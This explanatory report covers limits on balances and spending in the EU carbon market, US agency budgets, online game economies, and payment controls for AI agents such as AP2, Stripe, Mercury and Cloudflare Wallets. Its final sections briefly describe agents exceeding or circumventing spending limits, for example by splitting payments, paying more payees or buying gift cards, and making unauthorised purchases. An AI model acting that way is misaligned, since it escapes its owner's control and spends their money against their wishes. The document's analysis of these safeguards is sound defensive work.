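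Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, explain that France and Poland at first planned to allow banking unused allowances into 2008. They dropped the plan in negotiations with the European Commission, which settled the matter in March 2007. Because trial-phase allowances would expire, any surplus that governments had issued would not carry over into the next phase.

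### From €30 to almost nothing

An allowance cost €8 at the start of 2005 and between €25 and €30 by the spring of 2006. Until then, traders could only guess the companies' total emissions. In late April 2006, France, Spain and the Walloon region of Belgium published their verified emissions for 2005, which were lower than traders had expected. According to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006), the price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, then recovered to about €14.

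In 2005, companies across the EU emitted about 80 million tonnes less than their allowances permitted, a surplus of 4%. *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) puts the surplus for 2005 and 2006 together at about 3%. By the end of May 2007, the price of first-phase allowances was falling towards zero, while second-phase allowances cost up to €20.

A small surplus can make every allowance nearly worthless because allowances are identical. Suppose companies need 100 million allowances by the deadline and hold 103 million between them. The extra 3 million will be worthless after the deadline, so their owners will accept any price before then, and buyers have no reason to pay other sellers more. The price of all 103 million falls to almost zero. If companies held 97 million instead, buyers would bid the price up to the cost of breaking the rules.

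That cost was the €40 penalty plus the price of a second-phase allowance, because a company that paid the penalty still owed the missing allowance. Alberola and Chevallier use a formula by Ellerman and Parsons, who thought the phase was virtually certain to end with either a surplus or a shortage. The formula is *P₁* = *p*(40 + *P₂*), where *p* is the probability of a shortage and *P₁* and *P₂* are the prices of first-phase and second-phase allowances. With *P₂* at €20, a first-phase price of €12 implies a 20% chance of a shortage, and a price of €1 implies less than 2%.

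### What the expiry date added

The April 2006 crash was mainly a reaction to the surplus. Allowances for delivery in December 2008, to which the 2007 deadline did not apply, also fell sharply on the same news.

The expiry date explains the price gap that followed. If companies had been allowed to bank 2007 allowances for use in 2008, the price of those allowances could not have fallen far below the 2008 price. At 4% interest, an allowance that will be worth €20 in a year is worth about €19.20 today. Yet in the spring of 2007, the prices of a 2007 allowance and a 2008 allowance differed by nearly €20, even though each covered one tonne of the same gas.

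Banking would also have lowered the 2008 price somewhat by adding unused allowances to the second phase's supply. But if the surplus had stayed at 3% for three years and companies had carried all of it into a five-year phase with similar yearly allocations, supply would have grown by only 1.8%, which could hardly have pushed the price to zero.

Alberola and Chevallier also looked for the ban's effect in daily prices from July 2005 to May 2007. After allowing for energy prices, they found a link between price changes and the official letters in which France and the Commission discussed banking. They found no such link for Poland, although the published version of *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* reports that both countries' decisions contributed to the low prices. These results are weaker evidence than the price gap. The estimated effect of the French letters is positive,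 which would normally mean that prices did better around those dates, but Alberola and Chevallier read it as a sign that the ban pushed prices down.

Companies that had cut emissions while allowances were expensive lost the value of the allowances they had saved. They also had little reason to make further cuts before 2008. Alberola and Chevallier cite a simulation by Ehrhart and colleagues in which a ban on banking led to too little investment in cleaner technology before 2008, followed by a price peak and too much investment.

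### Surpluses that kept their value

The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which aimed to reduce acid rain, let power companies bank unused permits for later years. The limit on emissions was due to tighten, so companies cut emissions by more than they had to in the early years and kept the spare permits. Ellerman and Montero, quoted by Alberola and Chevallier, concluded that banking in this kind of market leads to larger cuts and higher prices early on.

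In theory, the price of a permit that people can bank rises at the rate of interest. If people expected it to rise faster, they would buy permits to hold, which would raise today's price. A study by Helfand and colleagues found that American prices did not follow this path exactly, so banking does not guarantee an efficient price. But a spare permit that can be banked is still worth something after the end of the year.

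The EU later allowed banking between phases. Companies carried 1.75 billion allowances from the second phase into the third, which began in 2013, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). That was more than 20 times the surplus of 2005. oEnergetice.cz's *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* reports that the price in 2015 was well below €10, though that was still far above zero. Companies could still use the allowances in later years, when governments would issue fewer. In July 2026 there was still a surplus of about a billion allowances, yet S&P Global reported a price of €79.11.

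### A soft cap on the total

The EU responded to the surplus by restricting the supply of new allowances. Since 2019 it has run the Market Stability Reserve, which takes in allowances that governments would otherwise have auctioned. Each year the Commission calculates how many allowances are in circulation, roughly by subtracting companies' emissions since 2008 from the supply, and the total determines what the reserve does over the next 12 months.

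| Allowances in circulation | Effect on auctions |
|---|---|
| Over 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of the total |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Under 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

At the end of 2025 the total was 1,023 million, about 190 million over the 833 million threshold. Governments will therefore auction 190 million fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, but no company will lose any that it already holds.

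The reserve is a soft cap on the total, less strict than the Bank of England's limit on stablecoins. The EU lets the total exceed its threshold, then issues less until companies have used up some of the excess.

Allowances can still expire, but only in the reserve, where any above a threshold of 400 million become invalid. By the European Commission's count, 3.2 billion have been cancelled this way. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending the cancellations, partly because of high energy prices. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that governments and Parliament agreed in October to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold to 700 million. According to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions.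 The deal takes effect three days after its official publication.

ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) describes broader changes that the Commission proposed in July. From 2028 the reserve would take in 12% of the total instead of 24%, and the full rate would apply above 947 million allowances. At the 2025 total, it would take in 123 million allowances instead of 190 million. All the thresholds would fall by 4% a year from 2029, because the market is shrinking and a fixed threshold would become looser relative to companies' emissions. M-Pesa's fixed cap had the opposite problem because rising prices made it tighter. EU leaders hope to agree on the reform by the end of March 2027.

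### The last week of the budget year

A common deadline also affects people who cannot sell what they have left. Most American federal agencies have to commit their yearly budget by 30 September or return whatever is left to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney studied 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion (*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, 2013). On average, 8.7% of a year's spending came in the last week, 4.9 times as much as in an ordinary week.

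In their model, an agency splits its budget between two halves of the year. Spending *x* in one half is worth *αv*(*x*), where *α* varies unpredictably with events, such as a flu outbreak, and each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. In the first half, the agency holds some money back in case *α* is high in the second. If *α* is low, the agency spends the money anyway, because unspent money is worth nothing to it. It might spend its last $2 million on furniture it values at only $500,000.

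Agencies may also spend leftover money because they fear that Congress will cut their next budget if they return it. But spending rose most at the end of the year on things such as furniture, office equipment, building repairs and computers, which fits the model because an agency can often buy these sooner or later without much harm.

The rushed purchases were also worse. Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 large computing projects, which the government scored on cost, timeliness and the opinion of the agency's chief information officer. For projects that began in the last week of the year, the odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published version, reports that 26% of last-week projects got one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% from the rest of the year.

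The Department of Justice can carry unused computing money into the following year. Its computing purchases rose much less at the end of the year than its other purchases or other agencies' computing purchases did, and the projects it bought then were no worse than those it bought earlier. Liebman and Mahoney warn that the result on quality comes from one agency and few contracts. Still, the department spent some of its money under the usual deadline and some without it, which allowed a comparison that nobody made in Wörgl.

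A short extension might be almost as good as removing the deadline. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, agencies that could carry money over freely would get as much value from 87 cents as they get from a dollar under the deadline. A three-month grace period would bring almost three-quarters of that gain, because it would give agencies enough time to avoid the least useful purchases. But agencies would have no reason to carry money over if Congress deducted it from their next budget.

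### One date or many

Suppose 1,000 holders each receive 100 credits a month and spend 90, and all credits expire on 31 December. By then each holder has 120 left. Together they have 120,000 credits to sell or spend in the same few days, and hardly anyone needs to buy any. An operator can avoid this rush by letting credits expire on a rolling basis, but that limits balances much less.

If each credit instead lasts for 12 months after the holder receives it, and holders spend their oldest credits first, no credits lapse for ten years, and each balance grows by 10 credits a month until it reaches 1,200. After that, 10 credits lapse from each balance every month. Those 10 are worth very little just before they lapse, but the price of newer credits need not fall, because buyers can tell them apart. But the balance is ten times the maximum under a common expiry date. To hold it to 120, the operator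 would have to make credits lapse after about five weeks.

The operator could also give each account its own yearly deadline, such as the anniversary of the day it opened. Every balance would still fall to zero once a year, but only about a twelfth of the accounts would reach their deadline each month. This works only if a credit keeps its original deadline when it changes hands. Otherwise two holders with deadlines six months apart could pass their credits back and forth and never lose any. But if credits keep their deadlines, anyone who accepts them as payment has to check when they expire, and a credit with a week left will buy less than one with eleven months left.

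## How do online games limit the wealth that players build up?

Game gold rarely expires, and its supply has no natural limit. Each time a player kills a monster, the game creates new coins as a reward. Designers call such a source of new money a faucet. More players or longer hours of play mean more coins, so prices tend to rise unless sinks destroy coins about as fast as faucets create them. Game Developer, a trade website, describes this as a serious and poorly understood problem in massively multiplayer games, where thousands of people share one economy.

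Typical sinks are sales taxes and fees for repairs or fast travel. According to Buteau's summary of *Virtual Economies*, a textbook by Vili Lehdonvirta and Edward Castronova, the main goal is to keep prices stable. Falling prices lead players to hoard money, while mild inflation encourages them to spend it.

The designers of Ultima Online, an early online game, tried a fixed total of gold that circulated in a closed loop, in effect an aggregate cap. Koster, one of the designers, recalls in *The evolution of UO's economy* that players hoarded the gold and the game had far too few sinks to get it back. Because the total was fixed, hoarding left less gold for everyone else.

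### How the coins add up in EVE Online

CCP Games, which makes the space game EVE Online, publishes monthly figures on the game's currency, ISK. New ISK enters the game through "faucets", which include bounties for destroying computer-controlled pirates and sales of certain commodities to computer-controlled buyers. On the forum thread for the January 2026 *Monthly Economic Report*, a player put the total amount of ISK at 2,379 trillion at the end of December. The table starts from that figure and uses invented amounts for the ISK created and destroyed.

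| Trillion ISK | Ordinary month | Month with faucets up 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 2,379 | 2,379 |
| Created by faucets | +200 | +234 |
| Destroyed by sinks | −180 | −180 |
| Stock at the end | 2,399 | 2,433 |
| Growth | 0.8% | 2.3% |

A 17% increase in faucets makes the stock grow almost three times as fast, because growth is the small difference between two large flows. Faucets rose by that much in March 2026, according to CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2026), and fell back the next month.

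The real balance is harder to work out. The same player noticed that the January chart began at 2,595 trillion ISK, 216 trillion more than the December chart ended with. The most likely explanation is a fault in the data. CCP Games had already warned in its *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for October that the faucet and money supply charts used different sources and did not match.

Prices in EVE Online were falling all this time. CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for February put mineral prices about 52% and ship prices about 21% lower than a year earlier, and noted that the velocity of ISK was still declining. Prices can therefore fall even while the game creates money, if players spend it more slowly or produce more goods.

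### Why Diablo II players priced goods in rings

Blizzard's action game Diablo II, released in 2000, capped the gold a character could hold. According to Blizzard's *The Basics*, a character could carry 10,000 gold per level and keep another 2.5 million in a private chest, so the maximum, at level 99, was 3.49 million. A character who died online lost a percentage of this gold equal to their level, up to 20%. At the maximum balance, one death cost 698,000 gold, and five deaths without earning more would take about two-thirds of the total. The penalty was much like demurrage, except that it depended on how often a character died instead of how long they held the gold.

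Players could avoid both the cap and the penalty by saving in items. They still needed gold for repairs and potions, but they rarely used it to trade with each other. *The Origins of Money in Diablo II* (Stein, 2021) describes how they bartered at first and gradually adopted certain items as money, such as runes, perfect gems and a ring called the Stone of Jordan. The best documentation is a message board where players arranged trades. *Endogenous currency formation in an online environment* (Salter and Stein, 2016) uses its records to trace how the new currency emerged and how stable it was. Players also wrote detailed price guides and regularly posted exchange rates, according to a Mises Institute review of the study.

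The cap was only one reason players preferred rings to gold for trading. DiabloWiki says gold was also too common, and merchants in the game sold almost none of the best items. Rhizome's *Skins, Chips, and Stone of Jordans* cites the carrying limit and the ease of earning gold. The cap did rule out gold for the most expensive trades, since nobody could accept more than 3.49 million for an item. But players might have preferred rings for those trades even without the cap.

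These items were a substitute store of value of the kind Keynes expected if governments taxed banknotes, and the cap on gold could not limit trade in them. The Billfold's *The Diablo Economy* (2013) recounts how players also sold them outside the game, for dollars on eBay, and continued secretly after eBay banned sales of virtual goods in 2007. Stein calls "gold farming" a misnomer in Diablo II because the valuable trade was in items.

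Grinding Gear Games built a substitute for gold into Path of Exile from the start. In the early version described in the company's *Dev Diary*, there was no gold, and players instead found and traded items that each did something useful, such as randomly changing a sword's powers. Players used up these items because they wanted the effects, and this removed the items from the economy. The company thought nearly all the usual gold sinks, which remove gold from a game's economy, were a burden that added no enjoyment. It reported that no testers had asked for gold, but it was judging its own design at an early stage.

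### World of Warcraft's rising cap

In World of Warcraft, where gold remained the normal currency, a character could originally hold about 214,748 gold. The limit was technical, because the game counted money in copper coins, 10,000 to one gold, and its software could not store a number above 2,147,483,647.

*World of Warcraft* caps the gold that each character can hold. Blizzard raised the cap to 999,999 gold in 2010, as Ease notes in *WotLK Classic Gold Cap Increased to 999,999*, and to 9,999,999 in 2016. Blizzard Watch's *Legion* (2016) reports that garrisons, bases that players build and run, had produced so much gold that many players had hit the old cap, some on more than one character. Players who reached the cap could keep earning on another character, so it did not limit their total wealth.

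The 2016 increase also allowed a larger sink, a new merchant who sold luxuries, including a mount for 2 million gold (Mein-MMO's *WoW*). Under the old cap, no character could have held enough gold to buy it. A low cap can therefore make it harder to remove money from the richest players, since it limits the price of anything designers can sell them.

By 2024 Blizzard was adding a bank that all characters on an account could share. A player of the test version found that it held up to 99,999,999 gold, according to Wowhead's *Warband Bank Gold Cap Discovered by Zanzarful in The War Within Alpha*. The limit for each character stayed the same.

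### RuneScape's limit on unequal trades

The British company Jagex tried much harder to keep gold inside its fantasy game RuneScape by limiting transfers. In May 2007 the game had a million subscribers paying $5 a month (Dobson, 2007, *Behind RuneScape's 1 Million Subscriber Success*), and other people played a basic version free. Gold sellers collected gold using bots, programs that play automatically, and sold it for real money on outside websites. They then had to deliver it inside the game, usually by giving the customer a large sum in exchange for something worthless.

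Jagex restricted trading in RuneScape to block the delivery of coins sold for real money. Its December 2007 announcement, *Trade and Drop Changes*, required the two sides of a trade to be within 3,000 coins of each other in value. A player could gain or lose no more than 3,000 coins through unequal trades every 15 minutes. The rule applied immediately to most new accounts, because sellers kept opening them to replace banned ones, and to everyone from early January 2008.

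Under this limit, a player could gain only 3,000 coins every 15 minutes, so delivering a million would take 334 trades over about 83 hours. Unlike the Chinese currency quota, the rule was hard to evade with extra accounts, because it capped what the customer could gain, however many accounts the seller used.

Jagex needed a price for every item to tell whether a trade was balanced. It had recently opened a central market, the Grand Exchange, where players could buy and sell only within 5% of the market price. Without that limit, a gold seller could have paid a customer a million coins for a bucket.

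Jagex also blocked other ways for sellers to deliver gold. They could drop it on the ground for a customer to pick up, so Jagex hid dropped items worth more than 3,000 coins from other players. A seller could also lose a fight on purpose and let the customer take the loot, so Jagex put dead players' belongings under gravestones that nobody else could open, and stopped players from killing each other for loot in the Wilderness area. It had already changed duels, shops and parties for the same reason.

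The restrictions inconvenienced honest players, who could no longer give friends large presents or win a rival's equipment in the Wilderness. Jagex soon relaxed the rule slightly. Its *Unbalanced Trade Removal* gave subscribers a margin of 3,000 to 30,000 coins, depending on how many quests they had completed. If two players had different margins, the lower one applied. This resembled the tiers for e-money, but players raised their limits by spending time on quests instead of showing an identity document. Later, Mod Mark announced in *Trade margin increase* a maximum of 60,000 coins for members with 270 quest points, which no member could yet reach because the game had only 269.

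### What the limits achieved and cost

The main evidence that the limits reduced gold selling comes from Jagex. About a year later, its co-founder Andrew Gower wrote in the *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that sales for real money had fallen massively and that botting and credit card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had seen. Many gold sellers had paid for accounts with stolen cards, and he believed the resulting fines could have bankrupted the company. He gave no figures and admitted that some selling continued.

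Players had found a way around the rule. They traded coins for "junk", items with an official price well above what anyone would pay, so a one-sided trade looked balanced. Gower was happy with this and said it did not allow sales for real money. He did not explain why a gold seller couldn't use the same method.

How many players left is also unclear. The fan-written RuneScape Wiki gives an unsourced estimate of over 60,000 cancelled subscriptions, about 6% of the total in May 2007, and says many belonged to bots. Jagex had expected to gain neither money nor members from the change, according to Engadget's *Runescape cracking down hard on RMT* (2007). But if many players did leave in anger, the loss apparently didn't last. RuneScape made £38 million in the year to March 2009, and Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, said the game was still growing (MCV's *Edinburgh Interactive*).

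Many players who stayed still wanted the old rules back. When Jagex asked for support, 1.2 million people signed a petition in under 24 hours, according to Gerhard's *Wilderness and Free Trade Referendum*. The referendum opened on 24 December 2010 and also drew over 1.2 million votes, more than 91% in favour (Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011)). Some of those votes may have come from gold sellers, who had an interest in the result.

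### After free trade returned

On 1 February 2011 Jagex removed RuneScape's limits on trades and let players set their own prices on the Grand Exchange. It was still fighting bots and gold sellers that year. Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012) reports that players found the game noticeably emptier after a mass removal of bots known as Bot Nuking Day.

This suggests that bots had become common again since Gower described them as rare, as one would expect if the old limits had worked. But the bots could have started returning before Jagex removed the limits, and some people use bots to advance their own characters rather than to sell gold.

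Jagex brought back a narrower limit in November 2011. As Gerhard explained in *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, new free accounts could give away no more than 25,000 coins' worth a day. Under the 2008 rule, even a player with the smallest margin could have given away 288,000 a day by trading every 15 minutes. But the new rule did not limit how much a player could receive, so 40 new accounts could give one player a million coins' worth in a day.

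Buying a subscription removed the restriction permanently, even if the player later cancelled it. A gold seller therefore had to pay only once to escape the restriction, but had to pay again after each ban. Gerhard predicted that the measures would make free accounts a hundred times less effective for gold farming.

In 2013 Jagex began to compete with the gold sellers. *An Important Message from Mod MMG* introduced Bonds, which a player could buy for real money and sell to another player for gold. The second player could use the Bond to pay for a subscription. Players still had no legal way to turn gold into cash. Reselling a Bond incurred a 10% charge, which took gold out of the game.

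### A sales tax and an item sink

The only independent test of whether a sink affects gold selling comes from Old School RuneScape, a separate version of RuneScape based on the 2007 game. In December 2021 Jagex began to take 1% of each sale on its Grand Exchange. MMO Fallout's *OSRS Begins Taxing Grand Exchange* (2021) reports that items under 100 gold were exempt and that the tax was capped at 5 million per item. Jagex used the proceeds to buy certain expensive items from players and delete them. These purchases are an item sink, which removes goods from the game but returns the gold to players.

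*Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) compared 34 items that Jagex began buying on 9 December, and 27 it added a week later, with similar expensive items that it did not buy. Buying these items for the item sink raised prices by about 7% in the first group and 14% in the second, with no clear change in how many players traded. The tax had no detectable effect on trading in items priced around 100 gold, but it reduced trading in items worth about 500 million by an estimated 7%, with a plausible range of 1% to 13%.

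Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues also tracked the prices that black-market sellers charged for gold. A million coins cost about 49.5 cents on average, and the price did not change significantly after Jagex introduced the tax and the item sink. They conclude that sales of gold for real money were largely unaffected.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. A gold seller who passed on the whole 1% tax would have charged only half a cent more per million coins, too little to notice when sellers' prices ranged from 45 to 58 cents. The evidence also doesn't include how much gold people bought, which could have changed even if the price did not.

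The item sink may even have helped some gold sellers. If a seller's bots collected an item whose price rose 7%, the seller earned about 6% more gold from it after tax. More generally, a sink that keeps gold scarce also keeps it valuable, which is good for the game but does not reduce people's reason to sell gold outside the game.

Bonds, the legal way to buy coins, had not eliminated the black market either. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues give two conflicting prices for a million coins bought through Bonds, $1.45 and $4.17. Black-market coins cost much less than either, but buyers risked being scammed or banned.

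Jagex has since doubled the tax to 2%. PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party* describes the protests and reports that Jagex wanted to curb inflation. Some of the tax still pays for the item sink, and the game destroys much of the rest, according to GamesRadar's *Defying the British dev behind their MMO's casual doubling of our taxes*. At the black-market prices of 2022, a gold seller could cover the whole 2% by charging one cent more per million coins.

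## What limits are now placed on the money AI agents can spend?

Companies that let AI agents spend real money mostly limit payments instead of balances, because most of these agents have no balance. They pay with their owner's card or bank account, and the owner decides how much they may spend, where, and whether a person has to approve the payment. Jagex also limited trades in RuneScape, but it did so because it could not police the outside websites where players bought gold.

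These systems connect agents to ordinary shops and money, so they are not bounded economies. Their designers mainly want to protect the agents' owners from fraud and mistakes.

### Agents that spend their owner's money

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI made available to some American subscribers in November, has one of the strictest approval rules for agent payments. It requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan (Pogorelec, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). The wallet holds no money. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the user's real card.

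OpenAI does not intend to keep asking users for approval indefinitely. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had reported that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide when the agent needs approval. A user might, for example, let an agent make purchases under $50 on its own and require approval for the rest.

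In October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which the company planned to launch within a month. Each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's account. The customer can either approve every purchase or let the agent buy within a spending limit, for which Walmart suggests $50, $100 or $200. Rijo (2026) notes in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that Walmart has not said whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. A limit of $100 could therefore mean $100 a month or $100 many times a day. Amazon, by contrast, blocks outside agents, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

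Businesses can give an agent a payment card. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) describes Agent Cards, which the financial technology company Mercury launched in August. The business sets a budget and chooses the merchants and spending categories, and the system declines anything else without human review. Mercury's *Agent cards* adds that an agent that goes out of control cannot issue itself more cards or raise its own limit. However, Mercury's *Adding a merchant lock* warns that a merchant may be able to force a charge through on a card locked to a different merchant.

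The payment company Stripe lets businesses issue virtual cards that stop working after one use and set limits on how much and how often a cardholder spends, according to its *Issuing for agents*. A business can also use its own software to approve or decline each transaction as it happens. With Stripe's Link wallet, an agent has to submit a request stating the amount and context of a purchase, and by default it gets a one-time card number for an ordinary checkout page, according to *Enable agents to spend*.

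### One purchase from mandate to settlement

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is the best documented of these arrangements. Any shop, wallet or agent developer can adopt its rules, which the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, now develops. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. An "open" mandate contains the user's conditions, and a "closed" one authorises a particular purchase.

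Suppose a user wants an agent to buy shoes while they are asleep. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. A trusted screen, such as the user's banking app, displays them for approval. This screen is not allowed to use a language model, so the agent cannot manipulate what it shows. The payment mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so no other program can use the mandate.

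The sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent spend up to $200 at one named shop and expires after an hour. The agent finds an item for $199 and signs closed mandates for it. The table shows the rest of the purchase, based on AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and, for the last step, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

| Step | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
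| The agent asks for a way to pay | The company that supplies the card details, and sometimes the card network | $199 is within the $200 limit, the shop is on the list and the payment belongs to this order |
| The agent sends the order | The shop | The order is the one it priced, and the goods meet the user's conditions |
| The shop asks for the money | The shop's payment processor | The card details are valid for this order |
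| The processor forwards the charge | The card issuer | Whether to approve the charge, as with any card payment |

If the price had been $201, the agent would have received an error message instead of card details. Once the payment goes through, the processor returns a signed receipt, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

These limits do not depend on the agent's good behaviour. AP2 is meant to constrain agents that nobody has reason to trust, so ordinary code must perform every check, even if the shop uses a language model for everything else. An agent that misunderstands or ignores its budget still cannot get card details for a $201 purchase. However, the protection depends on the limits the user signed, which an agent first drafted.

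### Agents with their own wallets

Cards are poorly suited to very small payments, such as a few cents for one answer from a language model. The x402 protocol lets a program pay for a web request with a stablecoin. The buyer's program signs a payment, and the seller's server passes it to an intermediary called a facilitator, which checks it and submits it to a blockchain. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, notes in its documentation that the facilitator never holds the money.

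An x402 payment can be for an exact sum or for anything up to a maximum. In an example from the blockchain network Polygon, the buyer authorises up to $0.05 for an answer of at most 4,096 tokens. The seller runs the model, measures the actual cost and charges that amount. The cap covers only one call, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls could spend $50 without exceeding it.

Cloudflare plans to add limits on the total an agent can spend. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes an Account Wallet, which holds the owner's stablecoins, and Virtual Wallets for the owner's agents. The owner can give each Virtual Wallet an allowance, a list of permitted sellers and a maximum transaction size. An employer could allow each employee $100 a week for AI models, and anyone who needed more could ask a person to raise the limit. According to Cloudflare, customers could only reserve a name for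 their wallet in August 2026.

Papper argues that a small allowance gives an agent more freedom, because an owner worries less about $10 than about $1,000. If each call costs at most five cents, $10 would pay for at least 200 calls, enough for the agent to compare many services without asking for approval.

Prepaid API credits can limit spending in a cruder way. If the owner turns off automatic reloading, an agent stuck in a loop can spend only the remaining credit.

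### Holding nothing or holding a little

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may not need their own money, only permission to spend the company's, so the company can keep its cash in one place. If it instead put $500 in a wallet for each of 1,000 agents, it would have $500,000 spread across small balances, much of it idle.

An agent that holds no money has, in effect, a balance cap of zero. But it can still spend its owner's money, which only the limits on payments protect. The table compares two hypothetical agents whose owner has $100,000 in the bank. One has a card with a limit of $500 a week, and the other has a wallet with $500 that a person has to refill.

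| | Card, $500 a week | Wallet with $500 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own balance | 0 | $500 at most, unless it earns money |
| Most it can spend in a week | $500 | $500 |
| Most it can spend in a year if nobody intervenes | $26,000 | $500 |
| Most it can spend if the payment limits fail | Up to $100,000 | $500 |

The wallet is safer if something goes wrong, because the agent cannot spend more than the wallet holds. This advantage is lost if the owner sets the wallet to refill automatically from the bank account, which most owners would probably want to do after a few interruptions.

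When an AP2 mandate lapses after an hour, the unspent money is still in the user's account, whereas expired prepaid credit is lost. The mandate therefore creates no breakage and gives the user no reason to rush to spend the rest. A designer can make permission to spend last only minutes, which would be unacceptable for credits that people had paid for.

An agent can build up value in other forms even if its balance is zero. If it has permission to shop, it could buy gift cards or prepaid credits and use them after that permission ends. Limiting the merchants and categories it can buy from would do more to prevent this than limiting the amount it can spend.

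If an agent earns money, a spending limit can make its balance larger. If its wallet takes in $300 a week and it may spend only $100, the balance grows by $200 a week and reaches $10,400 after a year. The owner could prevent this by having customers pay into the Account Wallet instead, or by transferring the agent's income there. Cloudflare expects its wallets to receive money as well as spend it, but Papper mentions no maximum balance.

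### What the limits cover

| | Each payment | Total or period | Merchants | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | – | – | – | Every purchase |
| Walmart Agent Profiles | Limit, but Walmart has not said what it covers | Same limit | Walmart and Sam's Club | Every purchase, or none within the limit |
| Mercury Agent Cards | – | Budget | Merchants and categories | Not required |
| Stripe cards for agents | Amount | Amount and frequency | Categories | Optional |
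| AP2 | Amount | Budget and frequency | List | Of the purchase or of the conditions |
| x402, "up to" payments | Maximum | – | – | – |
| Cloudflare Wallets (planned) | Maximum | Allowance | List | To exceed a limit |

A dash means only that the provider does not describe such a limit as part of the design. A user who approves every ChatGPT purchase can still refuse an expensive one.

None of these products caps an agent's balance, and most don't give the agent a balance at all. Cloudflare's allowance comes closest. It would work as a balance cap if the owner were the agent's only source of funds and topped up the agent's balance to a fixed level. OpenAI and Google cap prepaid API credit per customer, and a customer may have one agent or several hundred.

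### Payments in sequence

Limits on single payments are the easiest to get round, because an agent can pay again. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) criticizes the controls on agent payments for covering single payments but not sequences of them, leaving other software to deal with the total.

The complaint is too strong about amounts, because Cloudflare plans an allowance and AP2 has a budget that limits the total of all payments made under the same mandate. With a limit of $200 per payment and a budget of $1,000, an agent can make five payments of $200, and the sixth fails.

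But a budget is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment, because somebody has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent, and not everyone does. Farigate, which makes software for checking AP2 mandates, recorded budgets and frequency limits in its June 2026 version but did not yet enforce them. A user could have signed a $1,000 budget and wrongly assumed it was in force.

The running total can also go wrong when the owner changes the limit. At Dakota, a payments provider, owners used to have to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change a limit, which reset the total to zero. An agent that had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and got a new limit of $20,000 could spend all $20,000, for a total of $29,000 that month. Dakota now carries the earlier spending over, so the same agent would have $11,000 left. It also applies one set of caps to each payee and another to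 all payees together. Without the second set, an agent could get around a cap by paying more payees.

Each budget covers only one mandate, card or wallet. An owner with ten agents that may each spend $100 a week has agreed to spend up to $1,000 a week, perhaps without noticing. If the agents use cards from different companies, no single company sees the total. This is the problem of extra accounts again, except that here the owner often opens them.

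InfoQ's complaint is more convincing when applied to the combined effect of several payments. An agent could book three hotels for the same night and stay within its budget, and each booking could pass every check in AP2's sequence.

### Within the limit but wrong

An agent can also make bad purchases without breaking any limit. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, gives the example of a family holiday with a budget of $5,000 in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026). The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, but the user did not get the holiday they asked for.

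An agent can stay within its card's limit and still buy something the company didn't approve. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that has approved a renewal with a particular supplier, but whose agent might find a cheaper quote elsewhere and take it. A list of permitted merchants would prevent this purchase, but it would also stop the agent from finding better suppliers.

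Requiring the user to approve each purchase would catch some of these errors, since a user who reads the order might notice the wrong dates. Wagman thinks this requirement should be dropped, because an agent that has to ask every time is just a faster checkout button. She wants mandates to record the user's priorities and the cases in which the agent must ask, such as before buying anything nonrefundable. AP2 already does some of this. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000, and a shop that finds the request too vague can make the user come back and confirm. But AP2 can only enforce conditions that somebody thought to write down, and few people would think to specify that the hotel should be near the beach.

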